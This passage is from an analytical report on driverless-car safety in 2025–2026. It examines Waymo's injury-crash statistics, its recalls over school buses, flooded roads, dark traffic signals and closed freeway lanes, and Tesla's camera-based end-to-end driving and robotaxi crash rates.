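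With so few fatal crashes, one more fatal crash or a different benchmark can change the conclusion. If six were expected, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one or none only 1.7% of the time, so a count of one is good evidence that Waymo is safer. The chance of two or fewer would be 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. If only 3.3 were expected, the chance of one or none would be 16%.

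Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and does not report them separately. It points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but Waymo tested its own software. The low number of serious injuries is better evidence because it comes from real roads.

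### Careful drivers and newer cars

The human average in these comparisons includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone, as IIHS president David Harkey acknowledged in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A city that wants fewer people hurt on its roads should use this average, since Waymo would replace these drivers. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a lift from a sober, careful friend needs a comparison with sober, careful drivers. The average is also a low standard for claims that machines have matched human skill.

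Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively. To match Waymo's injury crash rate, attentive drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. If perfect attention and sobriety prevented half of all injury crashes, Waymo would still have 64% fewer than attentive, sober drivers. Those drivers would still be in crashes that other people caused, just as Waymo's record includes crashes in which a drunk or distracted person hit one of its cars.

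Newer cars often have automatic braking and other driver aids, so some of Waymo's advantage might come from being compared with older cars. The insurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. Compared with all human drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

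These percentages imply that people in newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. That difference explains little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims also partly reflect fault, unlike crash counts. But the driver of a new car can still be drunk, so the study does not settle the question about attention.

### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo has a model of an attentive driver, which it calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It uses the model to estimate what such a driver would have done in a particular crash, as it did after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica, California.

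At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left. The empty car hit a 9-year-old girl who was crossing mid-block in a school zone, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, records that she reported minor injuries and needed no medical transport. A remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services.

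According to Waymo's account in Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026), a girl stepped out from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6, so if the model is right, the software spared her a much worse injury.

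A rough calculation suggests that this advantage would come from braking earlier. Under hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 miles per hour to 6, but only 1.2 metres to slow to 14. The human driver in the model therefore starts to brake about two metres later, which at 17 miles per hour is a quarter of a second. A machine that monitors the road constantly could plausibly react that much faster.

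But the model appears to give the human driver the same approach speed as the Waymo car. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* objects that a careful person near a school would expect children to behave unpredictably and would treat a double-parked SUV as an extra hazard. The NHTSA document that opened the federal investigation describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area during drop-off time.

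On the same assumptions, a person who approached at 10 miles per hour and braked a quarter of a second later than the software would have had at least two metres in which to stop. Stopping at that speed takes about 1.2 metres, so the slower driver would not have hit her. Waymo's comparison is good evidence about reaction time, but it provides almost none about whether the car was cautious enough for a school area, which NHTSA is investigating. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the crash.

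One crash can't show that Waymo's cars generally drive dangerously near children. Waymo's 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians makes that unlikely, though the figure doesn't separate school streets from other streets.

### Empty cars, changing software and blocked roads

About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's driverless crashes were unoccupied, which lowers the injury rate however well the software drives, because there was nobody inside to hurt. Jang measured this effect across all driverless operators. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the 28% rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone.

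Waymo replies, persuasively, that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes show the same reduction as injury crashes. The institute's 68% figure also covers crashes of every severity, so it doesn't depend on someone being there to get hurt.

A harsher test is to count only miles with a passenger. If 47.9% of Waymo's miles were empty everywhere, as in California, its injury rate by this measure would be about 1.29 per million miles instead of 0.67, still 66% below the benchmark. But empty miles also add traffic. If fewer than about 18 of every 100 Waymo miles replaced human driving, the service would increase the total number of injury crashes in a city, even though its cars were safer than human drivers.

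Another problem is that Waymo pools miles from every software version, so its totals mix old and new systems. The company answers that recent miles make up most of the total and that it tests each new version before release. In June, Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at 220 million miles, but this agreement proves little because most of those miles were also in the earlier total.

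An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page, with figures that match the June release, gives 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and the current edition gives 841. Subtracting the earlier totals from the current ones isolates April to June 2026. If nothing else changed between editions, Waymo's cars had roughly 80% to 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in those months, so the newer software was doing about as well as the old.

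A running total would be slow to reveal a bad update. Suppose a new version doubled the injury rate for a month, during which the fleet drove 17 million miles. The fleet would have about 11 more injury crashes, but the published reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Quarterly figures for each software version would give a much better warning.

The comparison counts only crashes, so it leaves out blocked roads. If a Waymo car stops in an intersection and delays an ambulance without being hit, the injury figures do not change. Waymo responds that a crash does count when another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, such as when a driver swerves around it and hits someone else. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so this exclusion is fair when comparing crash rates. But the delay may also harm a patient waiting for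 that ambulance, and neither set of crash records would show it.

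## Failures at school buses, floods, power cuts and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's crash comparisons don't count incidents in which a car passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. Recall reports cover such incidents much better. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must tell NHTSA what goes wrong, how it discovered the problem and what it will do about it. Waymo owns all its cars and usually corrects a fault by sending them new software, so a "recall" seldom involves taking a car to a workshop.

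Waymo writes these reports itself. They are the best public evidence of what happened inside the software, but weaker evidence of how often it happened.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a conflict between two rules, one to stay stopped for a school bus and another to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles.

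The rule to stop for a school bus conflicts with the rule to clear the way for priority vehicles only when the software classifies the car as being in the way. Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do in a release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

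The rule about priority vehicles existed before the fault. Under the earlier prediction method, it apparently didn't conflict with the rule to stay stopped, so nobody had a reason to check which would take precedence. Waymo's repair gave precedence to staying stopped. A person who knows what the stop arm is for would not need that instruction, because children may be crossing and a bus with its arm out is not trying to leave.

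Waymo fixed the problem quickly. In the first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then went past it. Engineers noticed that such events were increasing and found the cause in October. On October 30, Waymo decided not to wait for its next regular release, and all 3,067 affected cars had the new software by November 17, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

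Cars continued to pass school buses after that date. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12. The bus had stopped in clear daylight to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the remote team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

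This failure differed from the one Waymo had repaired. The car had stopped correctly, and its software did not determine on its own that the car was in the way. But the software was uncertain about a bus with its signals on in good light, and it then acted on a wrong answer from the assistant that the car's own camera images could have contradicted. The assistant worked in the United States, so moving the overseas jobs there would not have prevented the failure.

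Five human drivers broke the same law at the same stop. Three went by in the lane beside the bus, one overtook the waiting Waymo car, and one followed the Waymo car past the bus. That last driver may have taken the Waymo car's departure as a sign that it was safe to go, but the other four had no such excuse.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on November 6, 2026 into whether the 2025 repair had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA found that most of the incidents came after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

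Most incidents could have come after the repair even if the weekly rate fell, because the period after it may be longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the public filing does not show the total and that the inquiry is not a finding. Suppose that 60 of every 100 incidents came after the repair. The other 40 would have happened in about nine weeks, between mid-September and mid-November 2025, or 4.4 a week. If the 60 were spread over the 38 or so school weeks that followed, the rate would have fallen to 1.6 a week.

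Waymo's own defence raises the possibility that the November 2025 repair achieved almost nothing. If the incidents stopped in March, as the citations did, all 60 fell within about 14 school weeks, at 4.3 a week, and some later change would have stopped them. NHTSA could settle this by publishing the dates of the incidents.

It is also unknown whether Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses more often than human drivers do. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not give the rate. The Austin bus carried cameras that photograph vehicles passing illegally, so school districts can count violations by Waymo's cars and by human drivers. To compare the rates, they would also need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

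### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), all 3,791 driverless cars then in the fleet could do the same on faster roads.

The report gives no cause. Stopping on a fast road has its own danger, since another vehicle may hit the car from behind, and the software has to weigh one risk against the other. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *L* the harm from driving into deep water and *S* the harm from stopping. Driving on slowly has the lower expected cost only if

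$$pL < S, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{S}{L}.$$

If losing control in deep water is 500 times as bad as stopping (an invented figure), the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 0.2%. A car could detect the danger correctly and still drive in if its software underestimated the harm of losing control, overestimated the harm of stopping, or had no way to decide to stop when the water was only possibly too deep.

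The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but it did not change how the cars respond to water. It was still developing a final remedy in May, when NHTSA reminded it in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to file one.

Keeping cars away from floods works only if someone can predict where the water will be. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restrictions had dealt only with higher-speed roads.

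A competent driver who can't judge the depth of the water stops short of it or turns round. Many people drive in anyway, because the water looks shallower than it is or because the car ahead got through. Waymo's car had identified the water as possibly impassable but didn't stop, whereas people who drive in usually fail to suspect danger.

### Dead traffic lights

In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled at dark junctions and blocked streets, and the company had to suspend its service. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. These figures may be unreliable, because Head Topics is a news aggregator and the same article misdescribes the Austin bus incident.

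Waymo explained afterwards that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires human drivers to do. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm before they crossed. This causes little delay when one signal fails, but when hundreds fail together, the requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and each waiting car may block the cars behind it.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Let 20 remote assistants each take half a minute to answer, so that together they handle 40 questions a minute. If 600 cars each ask one question an hour, only 10 arrive per minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut makes each moving car ask once every 10 minutes, 60 arrive per minute at first. The number of waiting cars *W* then grows until the cars still moving ask no more than the team can answer:

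$$\frac{600 - W}{10} = 40, \qquad W = 200.$$

A third of the fleet would be stopped, each car for about five minutes, even with every assistant working at full speed. Waymo could hire enough assistants for the worst hour of the year, but it would do better to reduce how often the cars request help. The software already had the right rule for a dark signal but needed to apply it with higher confidence.

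People also handle junctions badly when the traffic lights are out. Some drive straight through, and others lose track of whose turn it is. But each driver decides independently, so traffic usually keeps moving. Waymo's cars shared one queue, and a city-wide event could stop many of them for the same reason.

CBS News also lists traffic disruption involving Waymo's cars during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the state's newer rules provide for temporary exclusion zones during a public-safety incident. Driverless cars may not enter such a zone, and any already inside must leave. The rule should reduce the number of cars in the way, but a car waiting for an answer at a dark signal can't easily leave.

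### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's longest-running problem of 2026 began in Phoenix, where one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

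On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The recall report gives a cause that the Phoenix account did not: the software "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault could make a car swerve around a slow lorry into a coned-off lane, where the danger is greater.

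Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, described such a ride in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026). His car first tried to merge into other lanes. He said "it went through the cones and then sped up straight away." A patrol car chased it, and an officer shouted at it to stop. The Waymo then left the freeway at an exit.

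Waymo began installing a software fix on June 16, and all 3,871 affected cars had it by June 29. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow down when the car might be inside one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures, and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

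Sources disagree about when the cars returned to freeways. The recall report gives a start date of June 25. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29, and *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) describes a gradual return from late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo first sent out a few cars, or cars without passengers, and restored the public service a month later, but none of these sources confirms this.

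The cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn. Rivers reports that Waymo's November recall lists eight cases between October 1 and November 6. These presumably include the three cars that entered a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. On November 6, Waymo sent an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

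In another incident on November 6, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, driving slowly in front of the traffic to hold it back. A Waymo car tried to get around them and briefly went onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Waymo's June repair had improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles when they detected a possible construction zone, but this incident involved no construction.

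### The California order

The California DMV issued its order on November 11 and announced it on November 17. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the order bars both passenger service and testing with driverless cars, and that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard". By November 30, Waymo had no finished remedy and no date for ending its nationwide pause in driverless freeway rides.

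To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV hasn't said how much evidence it wants. By the rule of three, used above for deaths, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closures, without a single entry, to show with 95% confidence that its cars would enter fewer than one in 1,000. The cars would have to be running the final software, and the closures would have to resemble those they will meet later.

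California has acted more severely before. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless company. The Cruise car struck her and dragged her 20 feet, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. It had stopped after hitting her, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. Pulling over is usually safe after a crash, but here it injured her further because the software had misjudged what had happened. Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. Waymo has lost only its access to freeways, and none of the closure incidents that led to that order caused an injury.

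### What went wrong in each case

These failures need different remedies because a car may miss something, detect it but choose the wrong action, or ask for help that arrives late or is wrong. In a further case, covered by Waymo's second November recall, a car followed an officer's directions at a junction but crashed after something blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times.

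| Failure | Where the process broke down | What a competent driver would do |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong priority: clearing the way came before staying stopped | Wait until the signals end |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Unsure what it saw, then given a wrong answer | Recognise the signals and wait |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Right rule, but help came late | Treat the junction as a four-way stop |
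| Flooded road, April 2026 | Wrong choice after detecting the water | Stop or turn round |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Missed the closure signs | Read the sign and take another route |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Wrong priority, missed the zone, or both | Slow down and stay outside the cones |
| Officer hidden from view, 2026 | Lost sight of the officer | Remember the instruction and wait |

Better sensors would have helped in few of these cases. At the flooded road and the autumn school buses, the car had detected what it needed to. With the hidden officer, the car needed memory, because a driver who can no longer see the officer still remembers the last signal. The Phoenix ramps look most like a simple failure of recognition, and a map could help there. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told Johns that road agencies feed construction data into exchanges that connect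 to vehicles. Such data would cover planned closures but not a crew that arrives without notice, and they would not help a car work out what police want drivers to do at a row of patrol cars.

The cases where the system ranked rules wrongly matter most for judging how well it understands traffic. Waymo's engineers can put "stay stopped for a school bus" above "do not block a bus" once they know the two rules conflict. A good driver knows what each rule is for, and so can settle most such conflicts the first time they arise. Waymo's cars may also do this in many situations that never reach a recall report, and nobody outside the company can count those. But when the cars have failed, engineers have often fixed the problem by ranking the rules explicitly.

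Human drivers also enter closed lanes, usually when they are drunk, distracted or lost. The recall reports don't include a human rate for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether Waymo's cars do it more often. But the pattern is unusual, with five cars making the mistake in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. When a person misreads a set of cones, most of the drivers behind will still read them correctly, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake. This makes a confusing closure much more dangerous for the road crew.

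### Whether repairs carry over

Because the cars share software, a correction can also reach all of them. An earlier fault made Waymo's cars liable to hit chains, gates and similar barriers, and NHTSA recorded that the company had repaired every affected car by December 26, 2024. The later recalls concern different faults. Waymo also finished updating how its cars respond to officers directing traffic on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. A taxi firm with 4,000 human drivers could not teach them all a new response in a few weeks and rely on every one to follow it.

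On this view, a driverless-car company steadily works through the rare situations its fleet can't yet handle. Each fault embarrasses the company once and is then fixed in every car, while new human drivers keep repeating the last generation's errors. If that were generally true, the failures of 2026 would be a temporary effect of expansion.

The freeway closures are strong evidence against applying this view everywhere. Waymo changed its cars' behaviour after the Phoenix events in April, but seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area 29 days after the last Phoenix event. It changed the software again in June, and the entries resumed by October. It issued another update on November 6, and cars entered closed lanes three more times on November 9. The November 6 update may not have been a full repair, since it was meant only to reduce the cars' exposure to closures, but the June update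 was the official remedy for this defect.

The known cases suggest, roughly, that the June repair achieved little. Thirteen cars entered closures in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 did so in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. If the repair had prevented 90% of entries and nothing else had changed, the autumn count would have been one or two. Eleven entries would then have required about eight times as much freeway driving, or much more roadwork along Waymo's routes.

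Such changes can't be ruled out, because Waymo does not publish freeway miles for these periods. The fleet had grown by about a sixth, and freeway service had expanded to Austin. The cases also came in clusters, so the 11 cars may have encountered only a handful of closures, and several could have failed at the same badly marked site. The counts are not enough to estimate the repair's percentage effect reliably, but they make a large improvement unlikely.

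Entries took longer to recur after the June repair, which is some evidence in Waymo's favour. Only weeks passed between the end of the spring restrictions and the May entries, whereas the earliest entry in the November recall came at least nine weeks after freeway service returned, or 14 weeks if the June date is right. The repair may therefore have fixed the problem for many ordinary closures but not for more unusual ones. However, service returned gradually, so the longer gap could simply mean that fewer cars were on freeways.

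Repairs seem to last when the trigger is narrow. A gate is much the same everywhere, and engineers can state exactly which of two rules should take priority at a school bus. A freeway closure can be a sign on a ramp, a line of cones beside a moving lorry, or a few patrol cars holding back traffic, and crews lay it out differently each night. Waymo's repairs helped with some of these versions but did not enable the cars to recognize reliably that someone has closed the road, whatever form the closure takes.

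The school-bus record could still support either view, because NHTSA has not said what caused the later incidents. If most of them repeated the conflict between the two rules, Waymo failed to fix even a narrow fault. If they resembled the Austin case, in which the car stopped and received bad advice, the repair may have worked while a different weakness caused the same violation.

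## Tesla's attempt to learn driving from cameras and fleet data

Waymo's engineers have often fixed their cars' mistakes by programming which rule takes priority. Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, hopes to avoid most of that work by training a neural network on recordings of people driving. The idea is that, with enough examples, the network will respond to a closed lane or a school bus much as a good driver would. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, without lidar, radar or the detailed 3D maps that Waymo prepares for each city.

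By October 2026, Tesla's customers had driven more than 16 billion kilometres (about 10 billion miles) with the system switched on, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 37 times Waymo's driverless mileage, which makes Tesla's cars the place to look for evidence on whether enough driving data can replace extra sensors and detailed maps.

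### From video to a path

Tesla's network takes in video from eight cameras around the car and produces a path directly, whereas Waymo's software deals with a double-parked van in separate steps. Engineers call Tesla's approach "end-to-end" learning because they train the whole chain from image to path at once.

Each training example pairs a video clip $v_k$ with the path $y_k$ that the human driver then took. In the simplest version, engineers adjust the network's settings $\theta$ to minimise

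$$\sum_k \lVert f_\theta(v_k) - y_k \rVert^2,$$

the total squared distance between the network's paths and the human ones. This version fails at the van. If half of the drivers wait behind it and half swing out around it, the average of their paths runs into the van's rear corner. The network therefore has to assign probabilities to several paths and commit to one. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, calls this a "continuous probabilistic optimization" and argues that traditional rules for driver assistance don't fit it.

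Cameras suit Tesla's reliance on data because customers' cars carry the same kind of sensors as its robotaxis, so the company can learn from both. Boshouwers writes in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Musk also considered lidar and radar too expensive and unnecessary. But the network must infer distance from the images, and critics point out that sun can blind a camera and fog or snow can obscure its view.

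Most recorded driving is of little use for training the network, because one hour on an empty freeway is much like another. Tesla's engineers therefore select short clips from customers' cars, such as those showing a driver braking hard, a driver overriding the system, or a type of scene the network handles badly.

Copying people has a well-known weakness. Good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Suppose a network starts to drift with probability $\varepsilon$ in each second and never recovers. Over a drive of *T* seconds, it will spend on average about

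$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

seconds off course, as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000, that comes to 65 seconds in an hour. A network that recovered within five seconds would average less than 0.2 seconds. Further training in simulation addresses this problem, because engineers can let the network drift there and reward it for correcting itself. It works only as well as the simulator does. A network that has learned to avoid badly simulated cyclists may still hit real ones.

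A system that imitates human drivers can also learn their bad habits. Tesla asked European regulators to let its system exceed the speed limit where the surrounding traffic does. It examined 708 samples of such speeding and reported that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median vehicle around it. Matching traffic this way may be sensible on a motorway but would be dangerous near a school. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in such zones. The petitioner supplied three video links and reported no crashes, and nobody has shown that imitation caused the alleged speeding. NHTSA opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to investigate.

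### The supervised product and the robotaxis

Tesla's customers subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system that the owner must supervise, and in Europe Tesla has agreed to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving". The 10 billion miles come from this product. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in October, at $99 a month in the United States, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026).

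The robotaxi service uses a modified version of the software. It launched in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, and Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Rides without a monitor followed in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety monitor. The whole fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles in early December, according to a crowd-sourced count cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

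Most of these cars are ordinary Model Ys. On September 3, 2026, Tesla also began carrying Austin passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. By December the Cybercab was running in Dallas too, and Tesla planned to start in Miami on December 10.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit of the certification of Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, on the day the service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that certain standards don't apply to such a vehicle. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reported that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, with answers due by October 30. The audit concerns compliance with the standards and won't establish how well the software drives, although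 a passenger can't take over if it drives badly.

Tesla's robotaxis operate under much tighter limits than Waymo's. They drive mainly in restricted areas at low speeds and stay off highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). In September they ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., as Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reported. Tesla has since extended the hours in Austin, but in October it was still only planning to run around the clock, on faster roads and in a wider range of weather. These limits affect passengers as well as crash figures. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a Reuters reporter in Dallas whose trip took nearly two hours instead of the normal 20 minutes.

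Robotaxis have also crashed five times while Tesla's remote staff were driving them. In Dallas in August, a car stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the operator who took over drove into the SUV at about 0.4 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026). Other robotaxis hit a dumpster, a tree stump, a metal fence and a construction barrier.

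These crashes all happened at low speed, and they matter more as evidence of where the software gets stuck. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. It also found no crash with a remote driver among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote staff take over.

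### What the supervised miles show about safety

In November 2025, Tesla claimed that FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the average American driver. Tesla generally counts a collision as major when an airbag or another single-use restraint goes off, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), the safety engineer Philip Koopman objected that the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD puts a car in a bad position and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD.

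Tesla's human baseline for judging FSD is too broad. Its American average is based on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, which can happen without an airbag going off, and the average American car is more than 12 years old. On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD on and 1.5 million for the average driver, a ratio of 5.9. People driving Teslas themselves, with automatic braking and similar aids, went about 5 million miles per major collision, which lowers the ratio to 1.8.

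Even this fairer comparison has a serious problem, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Some invented figures show how much the choice can matter. Let FSD and human drivers be equally safe, with one major collision per 10 million easy miles and one per million hard miles. If 90% of FSD miles are easy but only half of manual miles are, the rates per million miles are

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19 \quad\text{for FSD}, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55 \quad\text{for people}.$$

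FSD would appear 65% safer even if it were no safer. Tesla reports reductions of 40% to 69%, depending on the class of road, and acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the scene. Comparing within a class of road removes some, but probably not all, of this bias.

These figures also measure the driver and the software together. If FSD makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99.9% of those mistakes, the car crashes only once every 10 million miles. Without the driver, the same software would crash once every 10,000 miles. Software can therefore have an excellent record under supervision and still be far from ready to drive alone.

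In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes with FSD on in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another into cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. That inquiry covers about 2.9 million vehicles, though not all of their owners use FSD.

The two inquiries have different implications for the choice of sensors. Radar can detect a vehicle through fog that hides it from a camera, so the poor-visibility crashes are the kind one would expect from a car that has only cameras. But a camera is the right sensor for a red light, since lidar can't tell red from green. If a car has a clear view of the signal and still drives through, the problem is what the network has learned. Neither inquiry shows whether FSD makes these mistakes more often than people do.

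Crashes have also risen with use. The newsletter Motorhead counted 414 airbag crashes off the highway between January and September 2026 with Tesla's driver-assistance systems reported as on, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. It says crashes rose faster than miles driven and points to an increase in city driving from 36% to 42% of FSD miles. That shift can't account for the rise on highways. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths, but redactions in the federal records make it hard to learn what the software did.

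### Counting the robotaxis' crashes

The robotaxis give a more direct measure, although their early miles also had a safety monitor.

| Period | Safety monitor in the car | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2025 | Yes | 9 | About 500,000 | About 55,000 |
| Launch to mid-January 2026 | Yes | 14 | About 800,000 | About 57,000 |
| January 22 to September 2026 | No | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 83,000 |

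*Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers* (Jacobs, 2026) compares the first of these rates with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate about nine times higher. The news site Electrek, which first made the comparison, estimated that human drivers crash every 200,000 miles once unreported crashes are included. By that estimate, the robotaxis would still crash nearly four times as often.

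But the two counts include different events. The robotaxi incidents in Fortune (2026) include backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph and into another fixed object at 2 mph. Across all 43 robotaxi reports available by November 2026, the median speed was 1 mph. Few people would call the police after a bump like that, and many wouldn't remember it when a researcher asked. Some of the robotaxis were standing still when another vehicle hit them.

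The insurance institute counted 21.6% of federal incidents as reportable, which allows a rough correction. If the same share applied to Tesla, its nine crashes would fall to about two, or one every 257,000 miles. The institute's human drivers had one every 246,000 miles, so the apparent ninefold gap would disappear.

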